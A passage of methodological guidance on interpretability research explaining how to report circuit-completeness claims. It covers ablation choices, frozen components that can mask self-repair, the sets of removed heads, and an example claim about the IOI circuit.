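A claim that a circuit is complete should first state the type of ablation, including the prompts that supplied the replacement values, the token positions, and whether the researchers ablated components or connections. These choices can change the same circuit's score.

A report of a completeness test should also state what the researcher froze, because a freeze that improves an importance estimate can invalidate the test. If a researcher freezes every later component and the normalisation scale, ablating H lowers the logit by 1.0 both in the full toy model and in a circuit containing only H. The responses match because the freeze has removed the self-repair that the test was meant to detect. To test whether a circuit responds to ablation as the model does, the researcher has to leave the later components free in both.

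Finally, the researcher should list the removed sets alongside the claim and explain how they chose them. Passing the test for the name movers is no evidence about the S-inhibition heads, and passing it for random sets is weak evidence about the worst case. For each set, the researcher should report the circuit's loss and the model's loss separately, with their signs, because the difference between them can be small for the wrong reasons.

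For the IOI circuit, a claim in this form would read roughly as follows. The 26 heads reproduce 87% of the model's logit difference under mean ablation over prompts with three unrelated names, with the MLPs and normalisation free to respond. Their output stays close to the model's when any one class of heads or any of ten random subsets is missing, but differs by up to 3.09 logits when the missing subset is chosen to expose a gap.
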